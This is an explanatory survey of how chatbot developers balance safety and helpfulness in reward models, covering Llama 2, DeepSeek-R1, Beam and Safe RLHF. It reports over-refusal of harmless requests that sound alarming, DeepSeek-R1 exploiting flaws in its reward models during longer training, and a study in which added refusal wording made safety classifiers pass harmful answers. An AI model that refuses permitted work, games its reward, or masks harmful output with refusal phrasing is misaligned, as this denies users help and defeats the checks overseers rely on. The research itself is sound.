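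Language models disagree too, both with each other and with people. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that judge models agreed with human raters on safety only 62–71% of the time, and on self-harm less than 60% of the time.

Disagreement can also be hard to see in a data set's totals. Chehbouni and colleagues had a second person label 400 of Anthropic's harmlessness examples as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. The two people put nearly the same share of examples in each category, but their agreement on individual examples was only 0.50 on Cohen's kappa.

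### Which refusal is better

Even people who agree that a chatbot should refuse may prefer different refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studied two data sets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

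The researchers then read samples of these split pairs and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. In MultiPref, 20% of the sampled pairs contained two refusals, and only 5% contained one refusal and one answer that complied. One request asked why Latinos are privileged. Annotators could reasonably prefer either the answer that gently questioned the idea or the one that apologised and corrected the user.

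In HelpSteer2, none of the sampled disagreements was between two refusals, and 4% were between refusing and complying. Part of MultiPref comes from Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, which tend to lead to refusals, so the two datasets probably differ because people labelled different kinds of requests.

Judge models have strong preferences on these disputed pairs. When annotators split between complying and refusing, the judge model chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%; the rest were ties. Between two refusals, it chose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time, and the one that criticised the request or the user's values 65% of the time. Refusals that stated a complete inability to comply lost 71% of the time. A reward model trained on this judge's labels would learn one particular style of refusal.

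### How a split vote becomes a confident score

When labellers have to choose between two answers, a choice between answers that seem equally good is recorded the same way as a strong preference. When several people label a pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

Suppose 60% of people prefer one style of refusal to another. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on every individual label would score the more popular style higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If five people vote on each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the more popular style wins 68% of the pairs and the gap grows to 0.77. With 101 people per pair, it wins about 98% and the gap is almost 4. Adding voters to each majority vote therefore increases the reward model's confidence, even though people are still split 60 to 40.

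Zhang and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in real reward models. When most annotators had called a pair a tie, a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters still gave the answer it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning. The average was 84% on pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two scores was a sign that people disagreed. On MultiPref, using the gap to predict disagreement was slightly worse than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.46 for a model trained on majority votes and 0.44 for one trained on every individual label.

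A weak preference and a divided public can produce the same gap. A gap of 0.41 might mean that everyone finds one refusal slightly better, or that 60% strongly prefer it and 40% strongly prefer the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same loss of information in their theory of hidden context.

The judge model picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of those MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

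### Ties, graded labels and distributions

The simplest fix is to let labellers declare a tie, so they don't have to invent a preference between two equally good refusals. If a developer also records split votes as ties, though, the reward model learns to give both answers the same score. That may be fine when labellers are split between two styles of refusal, but when they are split between refusing and giving dangerous instructions, equal scores mean the chatbot isn't rewarded more for refusing.

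Developers often discard ties, but discarding ties and split votes removes the borderline cases from which the model might have learned most. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose removing test prompts on which people are likely to disagree. They ranked the prompts in WildBench, a test based on real users' requests, by how divisive the answers were likely to be. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 produced disagreements between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge model preferred complying every time. Removing these prompts would stop the test from penalising cautious chatbots, but it would also remove some of the evidence on whether they refuse too much.

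Graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", record how strong a preference is, but averaging them can hide disagreement. If two annotators significantly prefer a refusal and two others significantly prefer the complying answer, the average is zero, the same as if all four had called it a tie. In 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. The strength of a preference also doesn't measure harm, since an annotator may feel more strongly about a preachy tone than about a dangerous detail.

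The third repair is to predict a distribution of scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did with Anthropic's data. In the version that Zhang and colleagues developed, each answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of answers A and B then follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

Here ρ accounts for people judging similar answers alike, and the researchers base it on how many annotators called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. For B, the cutoffs are −0.5 and −1.5. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches the share of annotators who chose it.

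Suppose the mean difference is 0.4. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 54% of people will call the pair a tie and that almost nobody will significantly prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 29% will significantly prefer A and 17% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give only the difference of 0.4 in both cases.

On MultiPref, this method predicted individual preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model, with 66.4% accuracy against 66.3%. It was better at recognising pairs on which people disagreed, with an area under the curve of 0.62 against 0.46. That is still a weak signal, because given one disputed pair and one undisputed pair, the method would pick out the disputed one only about 62% of the time.

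The method also costs more because it needs several labels per pair. Reinforcement learning still requires a single number, so the developer must choose between the mean and a more cautious score. That choice can favour refusals or count against them, depending on which answers divide people more. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot this way, so they don't have results on how its refusals would change. A wide distribution also doesn't show why people disagree, since raters who misread the task can widen it as much as raters with a real objection.

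## Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1: a separate safety reward model

For Llama 2, a family of open chatbots released in July 2023, Meta trained separate reward models on its helpfulness and safety labels and wrote a rule that decides which model scores each answer. *Llama 2* (2023) attributes this choice to the conflict seen in Anthropic's pooled data. A single reward model has to both pick the better answer and detect whether the request is an attempt to provoke something harmful. Meta expected this to be easier with two models than with one.

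### What each model learned from

Meta's labellers wrote a request, saw two answers from different versions of the chatbot, and chose the better one. Some compared answers for helpfulness, while others wrote requests meant to provoke an unsafe answer and chose the safer of the two. They made about 1.4 million comparisons over 14 weekly batches.

Anthropic had left "harmful" undefined, but Meta gave its safety labellers written guidelines. These covered crime, hateful or harmful activities such as self-harm, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. A good answer was supposed to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then give more information if possible.

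The safety labellers also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out any pair in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, assuming that people will also prefer the safer answer. As a result, no pair in the safety data directly trains a reward model to score a dangerous answer above a safe refusal.

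The two models' training data overlapped. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Helpfulness data made up the other 10% of its training mix and mostly helped it choose between two safe answers. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, including some of the safety comparisons.

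### How each did on the other's test

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, one answer "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, one answer "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

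Llama 2's helpfulness and safety reward models each did best on their own subject, but unlike Anthropic's single-objective models, neither fell below 50% accuracy on the other's. The helpfulness model came within two percentage points of the safety model on Meta's safety test, presumably because its training data also included safety comparisons.

That makes the helpfulness model a rough stand-in for a single pooled model, so comparing it with the safety model suggests how much the split improved accuracy. The safety model was 1.7 points more accurate over all safety pairs. The gain was larger on pairs where the labeller saw a large difference between the answers, with the error rate falling from 10.1% to 5.7%. The two models' data also differed in other ways, so these figures are only a guide.

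The safety reward model chose correctly 94.3% of the time when one answer was safe and the other wasn't. Its overall accuracy was only 64.5%, and most of its errors came from pairs in which both answers were safe (56.9% correct) or both were unsafe (59.9%).

Meta also added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, the share of unsafe answers that the model identified rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on pairs rose by less than one percentage point. To combine the two models, Meta needed a score that marks an answer as unsafe, which the standard loss doesn't provide.

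### The switching rule

Both models' scores run from 0 to 1. Meta tagged the prompts in its training set that might lead to unsafe answers, and used this rule during reinforcement learning with PPO:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then puts the chosen score on an unbounded scale, standardises it and subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

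Three requests show how the rule works. In the first, the user asks the chatbot to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. In the second, the user wants to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. In the third, the user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The scores come from examples in *Llama 2*, except those for the answer that helps with the fraud, which are invented for illustration.

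| Request | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Accepts | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Pizza | Declines | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Cars | Helps | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cars | Refuses | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Dessert | Describes a dish | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Dessert | Refuses | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

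The pizza request is harmless and would normally have no tag. Both safety scores are above 0.15, so the helpfulness scores are used, and accepting scores much higher than refusing. The request about cars should have a tag, and with it the refusal scores much higher. If Meta had failed to tag that request, the helpful answer would fall below the safety threshold and get 0.05, so the refusal would still score higher, but only by 0.15.

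For the dessert question, the tag determines which response wins. Without a tag, the attempted answer wins, even though it describes the wrong dish and gets a low helpfulness score. With a tag, the reward comes from the safety model, which mistakenly scores the needless refusal higher, at 0.92 to 0.53. A tag would also make the refusal win for the pizza request, where declining has a slightly higher safety score.

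A mistaken safety score can also distort the reward on an untagged prompt if it falls below 0.15. In another of Meta's examples, a user taking part in a comedy roast asks for "hilariously spicy" insults. A joke about a mother's weight scored 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness, a joke about wrinkles scored 0.18 and 0.66, and a refusal scored 0.93 and 0.38. If the prompt is untagged, the rewards are 0.05, 0.66 and 0.38 respectively. The jokes' safety scores differ by only 0.13, yet the first joke's reward is far below the refusal's and the second joke's is far above it. If the content policy allows rude jokes at a roast, the score of 0.05 is an error, and it trains the chatbot to refuse.

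Meta chose a threshold of 0.15 because 89% of the answers scoring below it on the safety test were unsafe. That test consists of provocative requests, and unsafe answers are much rarer elsewhere. By the shares above, about 44% of the answers in the safety data were unsafe. If the test had the same mix, roughly 5% of its safe answers also fell below the threshold. If the same error rate held for ordinary requests, where perhaps 1% of answers are unsafe, more than nine in ten of the answers below the threshold would be safe. The real error rate on ordinary requests is probably lower, since fewer of them mention anything alarming.

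The threshold also caught only 55% of the unsafe answers on the safety test. When a user asked how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, the chatbot's explanation scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward would be 0.98 unless the prompt was tagged, in which case it would be 0.21.

### What more safety data did

Meta trained six versions of the chatbot on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, but varied how much safety data each version got, from none to about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the average safety score on provocative requests rose and the lowest scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score on ordinary requests stayed about the same.

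These results are scores from Meta's own reward models, not counts of safety violations. If the safety model overrates refusals, a chatbot that refuses too much will look safer. Meta also had people check the finished chatbots on about 2,000 provocative prompts, with three raters for each answer. The 34-billion-parameter version broke the safety guidelines around 4% of the time, about as often as Falcon, a rival whose short answers gave it fewer chances to break them. But this check doesn't compare different amounts of safety data.

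Meta measured false refusals separately, using a model trained to detect them. On the ordinary helpfulness test, they rose from 0.006% to 0.05% of answers (from one refusal to eight). On 210 harmless requests chosen for their alarming wording, they rose from 15% to 27%. Chatbots refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, or to help with a "bomb drink" for a party. The average helpfulness score couldn't reveal this because the ordinary test contains few such requests.

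Another part of Meta's training, context distillation, produced needless refusals. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a provocative prompt, collected the chatbot's answer, and trained the chatbot to give that answer without the instruction. Some of the new answers were vague or refused for no good reason, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety model scored it above the original. This check can't remove a needless refusal that the safety model scores higher, as it did with the dessert.

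### Llama 2's over-refusal in outside tests

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, found that Llama 2 refused many safe questions, though fewer without Meta's original system prompt. The results by question type for the 70-billion-parameter version show how much the wording mattered.

| Type of safe question | Full refusals with instructions | Full refusals without |
|---|---|---|
| Safe contexts, such as video games | 96% | 60% |
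| Harmless targets | 40% | 8% |
| Definitions | 40% | 4% |
| Historical events | 32% | 4% |
| Words with a second meaning | 28% | 8% |

Each type has only 25 questions, so each answer changes the score by four percentage points. Without the instructions, Llama 2 would explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft but wouldn't help a user beat their partner at checkers.

Removing the instructions made Llama 2 only slightly less safe. Full refusals of the unsafe questions fell from 99.5% to 97.5%, and Llama 2 partly refused the rest. Much of the over-refusal was therefore unnecessary, even by a very cautious developer's standards. Llama 2 still fully or partly refused about 30% of the safe questions, close to the 27% that Meta found on its own set of harmless requests that sound alarming.

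XSTest measures the finished chatbot, so it can't show how much of this came from the safety reward model rather than from example answers or context distillation. Meta's experiment is better evidence that the safety data contributed, because it changed only the amount of that data. It doesn't test the switching rule, though. Showing whether that rule increased or reduced over-refusal would require comparing chatbots trained with and without it.

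### DeepSeek-R1: labels instead of comparisons

DeepSeek also used two reward models for R1, a chatbot that writes out long reasoning before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines.

DeepSeek made the helpfulness pairs by having its earlier chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek then averaged the verdicts, kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the data so that chosen answers weren't longer than rejected ones overall. The instructions covered correctness, relevance, concision and creativity, but not harm, so like UltraFeedback's, they gave the judge no explicit reason to mark down a dangerous answer.

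The safety model doesn't compare answers at all. DeepSeek trained it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones individually. The usual loss for such labels, with s as the model's score, is

loss = −log σ(s) for a safe answer

loss = −log(1 − σ(s)) for an unsafe answer

With this loss, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, a score above zero means that the model predicts the answer is more likely safe than unsafe.

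Safe/unsafe labels and comparisons can also lead to different scores for refusals. When the programmer asks how to kill a Python process, an explanation and a needless refusal are both safe, so a model trained on safe/unsafe labels should score both highly. A labeller who has to pick the safer of the two might choose the refusal just because nothing in it could go wrong. If most labellers did so, a model trained on comparisons would learn to score the refusal higher. Nearly half of Meta's safety pairs contained two safe answers, so this may be one source of Llama 2's over-refusal, though Meta didn't test it.

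DeepSeek's supplement describes both reward models as trained on ranked answers, which doesn't fit the safe and unsafe labels in the main text.

DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model scores only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model scores the reasoning as well. If the reasoning contains instructions for making a poison, the safety model can penalise them even when R1 refuses to share them in its final answer.

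DeepSeek combines the scores more simply than Meta does, without a threshold. Every general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set (about 66,000 prompts) or the safety set (12,000), and only the matching reward model grades the answer. The answer to a dangerous request is therefore not graded for safety if the request ends up in the helpfulness set. If a harmless request ends up in the safety set, R1 gets no more reward for answering it than for refusing, since a refusal is just as safe.

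DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them led R1 to exploit flaws in their scores. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of GPT-4o from May 2024, and considerably better with a separate risk-control system added. Like the XSTest results for Llama 2, this rating reflects the whole training process, so we can't tell from it what the safety reward model contributed.

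### Who decides which score counts

Separate reward models for safety and helpfulness make the labels easier to interpret. Labellers judging whether an answer is safe don't also have to weigh its usefulness, and a refusal that loses on helpfulness doesn't train the safety model to score refusals lower. Developers can also add safety data or change the safety guidelines without retraining the helpfulness model.

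Using separate reward models moves the conflict between helpfulness and safety into the rule that combines their scores. Meta has to tag prompts and choose a threshold, and DeepSeek has to sort prompts into two sets. These decisions are visible, unlike the balance between the objectives in a pooled data set. But a tag applies to the whole prompt, and once the safety score governs, a detailed safe answer has no advantage over a curt refusal unless the safety model scores it higher. The problem is worst for requests that only sound dangerous, because people are likely to tag them by mistake. Safe RLHF avoids an all-or-nothing switch by treating safety as a limit while still rewarding helpfulness.

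The separate scores are probably worth having when a developer has reliable safety labels and can check the tags. The Llama 2 results suggest that the developer needs to check the tags on many harmless requests with alarming wording, as well as on ordinary requests.

### Reports from 2026

DeepSeek has since moved away from reward models that return only a number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a generative reward model for tasks that a program can't easily check. It reasons about an answer in writing and grades it against a rubric. The chatbot itself does the grading, and training improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek says this takes far fewer human labels. The developer would still have to choose the rubric's criteria for sensitive requests.

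Other researchers have kept a separate safety score but made its standard adjustable. The model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) takes the developer's written safety guidelines as input along with the answer. Its training data includes stricter and looser versions of the guidelines so that it learns to distinguish borderline violations from severe ones. A developer could then allow rude jokes at a comedy roast by changing the guidelines instead of collecting new labels. Someone would still have to decide how much safety should count against helpfulness.

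The developer Reflection separated safety from capabilities in a different way for Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained one teacher model for capabilities and another for safety and general alignment, then trained Beam to learn from both. During the safety teacher's reinforcement learning, a judge model classified each response as answering, refusing or pivoting to something else. Every task had a label indicating whether the request was harmful.

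| Request | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answering | Refusing or pivoting |
| Harmful | Refusing or pivoting | Answering |

This corrects the main weakness of the switching rule, because refusing a harmless request now fails even when the request is part of the safety data. The judge also gets information that an ordinary reward model lacks, such as the plain request hidden inside a jailbreak. But its verdict depends heavily on the label, and requests that fall between the two columns fit poorly in either. Partial compliance also has to be classed as one of the three behaviours.

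Beam's training still favored refusal, perhaps partly because Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reinforcement learning raised the safety teacher's success on harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its success on harmless ones by 10.5%, relative to the model before this stage. Merging the two teachers then reversed much of this change, lowering success on harmful requests by 4.4% and raising it on harmless ones by 9.9%. If these changes compound, success rose by about 3.5% overall on harmful requests and fell by about 1.6% on harmless ones. The finished Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of the harmful requests in Reflection's conversation tests and answered 81.5% of the harmless ones.

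In an earlier round, Reflection increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while success on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. Anthropic's larger reward models had also handled both kinds of request better.

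## Safe RLHF: safety as a limit rather than a preference

Meta's rule for Llama 2 rewards each answer with either its safety score or its helpfulness score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, 2023) uses both scores for every answer. It trains a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a fixed limit. Training puts more weight on safety when the chatbot exceeds the limit and shifts back toward helpfulness when it is comfortably within it.

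### Two judgements of every answer

Labellers first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations, drug abuse and self-harm. They marked the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete plan ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

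Anthropic's workers judged ordinary requests only for helpfulness and provocative ones only for harm. In the Peking data, every pair has a label for helpfulness and another for harm, so a model can't use the subject of a request to predict which standard the labeller applied.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) published data of this kind together with the labellers' instructions. Dai and colleagues based their own instructions on these. When ranking answers for helpfulness, labellers had to ignore law and morality, so a more detailed and practical plan for a crime ranked higher. For harmlessness, they had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. A bare refusal counted as safe, but an answer that added advice, facts or moral guidance counted as safer.

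The larger release of BeaverTails has about 334,000 safety labels on 100,000 different answers, and 362,000 comparisons for each of the two rankings. Labellers agreed on 82% of the safety labels but only about 61–62% of the comparisons. At first they judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers so often that much of the ranking data was useless. Separating the two steps raised agreement by about 15%.

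Some answers in BeaverTails are safe only because the chatbot failed at the task, as in Anthropic's data. Chehbouni and colleagues ran a classifier over the answers that BeaverTails labels harmless and found that 19% were unhelpful.

### A cost with a meaningful zero

The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second model, the cost model, learned to score harm, so a higher score is worse. Its loss for each pair of answers is

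loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s(worse) × C(worse)) − log σ(s(better) × C(better))

C is the cost, "worse" is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term trains the model to rank answers by harm. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues derived this dividing line by treating each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero and is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. In the first round of training, the sign of the cost matched the safety label 95.6% of the time, and the model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly. In the next two rounds, after the researchers added prompts designed to get unsafe answers from the chatbot, the sign matched the label only about 85% of the time.

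The ranking term seems to matter as well as the labels. Ji and colleagues replaced the BeaverTails cost model with classifiers that detected only the 14 kinds of harm. With the original cost model, the trained chatbot beat its starting model on harmlessness in 82.6% of GPT-4's comparisons. With the classifiers, it did so in 59.1% or 64.5%, depending on how the classifiers' outputs were combined. A classifier does little to show which of two unsafe answers is worse, so training rewards partial improvements less.

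### How the multiplier rises and falls

Ideally, the chatbot would maximise helpfulness without ever giving an answer whose cost was above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule on every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ limit

R is the reward model's helpfulness score. The limit was zero in the first round and −3 in the other two.

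To enforce it, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, each answer earns

(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

As training proceeds, the algorithm keeps a running average of the costs and adjusts the price:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

Here α sets how fast λ changes. An average cost above the limit raises λ, and one below the limit lowers it.

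Suppose the limit is zero, α is 0.04 and λ starts at 1. A user makes a dangerous request. Detailed instructions have a helpfulness score of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a helpfulness score of −2 and a cost of −2. The last column shows how much higher the instructions score than the refusal after each adjustment to λ.

| Average cost over all prompts | New λ | Lead of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
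| (start) | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 5 | 1.22 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 1.49 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.67 | −0.63 |
| −1 | 1.56 | −0.49 |
| −3 | 1.30 | −0.08 |

At first the instructions score higher than the refusal. After two adjustments the refusal scores higher, and the chatbot starts learning to refuse. Once the average cost drops below zero, λ falls and helpfulness gets more weight again. If λ fell below 1.25, the instructions would again score higher, and the average cost would eventually rise, pushing λ back up.

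### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot trained on 52,000 example answers without much attention to safety. In each round they collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and used them to train the chatbot. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to get harmful answers from the latest version and added the prompts that succeeded.

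People judged 53.1% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% for Beaver-v3, the chatbot after the third round. In direct comparisons, both GPT-4 and human judges rated Beaver-v3 more helpful and less harmful than Alpaca. The gains are in Elo points, and the percentage for each gain shows how often Beaver-v3 would beat Alpaca with that lead.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
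|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |
| People | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |

The evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public data sets and the researchers' own attacks. The gain in helpfulness is therefore weak evidence about how the model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The researchers also tried giving harm a fixed weight ν, using R − νC as the reward, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Training with ν at 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and training with ν at 0.5 or less sacrificed safety. Even with ν at 1 and 2, the chatbot improved less than with Safe RLHF.

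In theory, though, once λ settles, Safe RLHF rewards the same combination of helpfulness and harm as a fixed penalty weight of that size. Its advantage would have to come from finding a good weight or from changing the weight during training. The seven fixed weights tested leave wide gaps, such as the one between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight might have done as well as Safe RLHF. But because Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training, the developer doesn't have to search for that weight.

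In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later compared separate labels with a single overall preference. They released a successor to BeaverTails with 265,000 labelled answers, 19 categories of harm, three levels of severity and both kinds of preference label. They trained three versions of Alpaca on each kind and measured how often each trained model beat its starting model.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, single label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
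|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

All three models did better on both measures with separate labels. But the researchers used ordinary RLHF with the single labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones, so the training method could also have contributed to the gain. Separate labels were also more consistent. In the original Safe RLHF study, labellers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

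### What an average limit allows

A chatbot can keep its average cost within a limit and still give dangerous answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. A limit of −3 would catch this case, but not one in which the safe answer had a cost of −11.

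The problem also appeared in training. Peng and colleagues took a chatbot whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer. They then replaced the cost in the penalty with

max(C, 0)

so that a safe answer counts as zero however low its cost is. In the example, the two answers now average 2.5, because the safe one can't offset the other. Training with this penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers. It still relies on the cost model, so a dangerous answer that wrongly gets a cost below zero escapes the penalty altogether.

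As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out, Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished chatbot will meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two versions of the method that learn from human comparisons without fitting a reward model, and proves that they converge on the best solution. In November 2026, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) added a stricter condition that every version of the chatbot run during training, including the slightly altered copies that gather feedback, must meet the limits with high probability. Both 2026 methods still limit an expected total, so a chatbot could satisfy them and occasionally give a dangerous answer.

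### Refusal wording as a shortcut

When a researcher asked Beaver-v1 about the ideal murder weapon, it declined, discussed the merits of knives and guns, and declined again. A scorer that treated any answer containing a refusal as safe would pass this one. Any separate safety model could learn to score this way, because most refusals in its training data are safe.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine safety classifiers for this fault by adding a short refusal to harmful answers and leaving the harmful content unchanged. In one test, at least one of three such refusals reversed the verdict of WildGuard, a widely used classifier, on 38% of the harmful answers, while neutral sentences did so on under 1%. In a second test, refusals reversed its verdict on 59%. Smaller classifiers were usually easier to mislead than larger ones from the same family.

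WildGuard's training data may explain this. The data set, WildGuardMix, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, none of them labelled "harmful". Two classifiers trained on a different data set, Aegis2, were much harder to mislead. Added refusals reversed their verdicts on only 5–6% of the harmful answers, little more than neutral sentences did. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe answers that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative. The classifiers also differ in other ways, so the data may not be the whole explanation.

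Skywork took the safety pairs for its reward models from WildGuardMix, so those models may have the same weakness. Their high scores on RewardBench wouldn't show it, because that benchmark compares genuine refusals with harmful answers.

Feng and colleagues removed much of the fault without retraining by switching off a small set of internal components in seven of the classifiers. The average share of reversed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The classifiers still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before, so recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety must depend on partly different components.

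Judge models have a similar bias. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 of these models to compare an answer with an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the version without the apology by a net 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus rated nearly every pair a tie.

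The bias was smaller in realistic comparisons between two chatbots. Adding apologies to all of one chatbot's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Five judges shifted by 10 points or more, while Command R again penalised apologies, by 8 points. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less affected by apologies. If most safe answers in a test contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies. Panels of judges did better, but even the best panels remained sensitive to wording.

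This casts some doubt on GPT-4's ratings of Beaver. Human judges also found Beaver-v3 much less harmful than Alpaca, so apologetic wording can't explain the whole improvement. The comparison with fixed harm penalties relied on GPT-4 alone, so it is less reliable.

It is unclear whether Beaver's cost model learned the shortcut. Labellers judged the content of each answer, and the attacks before the second and third rounds exposed refusals that contained harmful advice. Some of those probably entered the training data labelled "unsafe", which would weaken the link between refusing and being labelled safe. One could test this directly by adding refusal wording to harmful answers and checking whether their costs fell below zero.

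The wording of refusals can also cause problems in the chatbot. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They trained small language models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied after this training. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless questions with alarming words.

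| Replies in the training data | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal, and reasons that named the requested action reduced it further. The same changes helped Mistral 7B, which answered 75% of XSTest's safe questions with reasons only, up from 49%. Both models also became slightly more willing to answer plainly harmful requests. On four tests that included attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions, reasons alone were about as safe as reasons with a statement.

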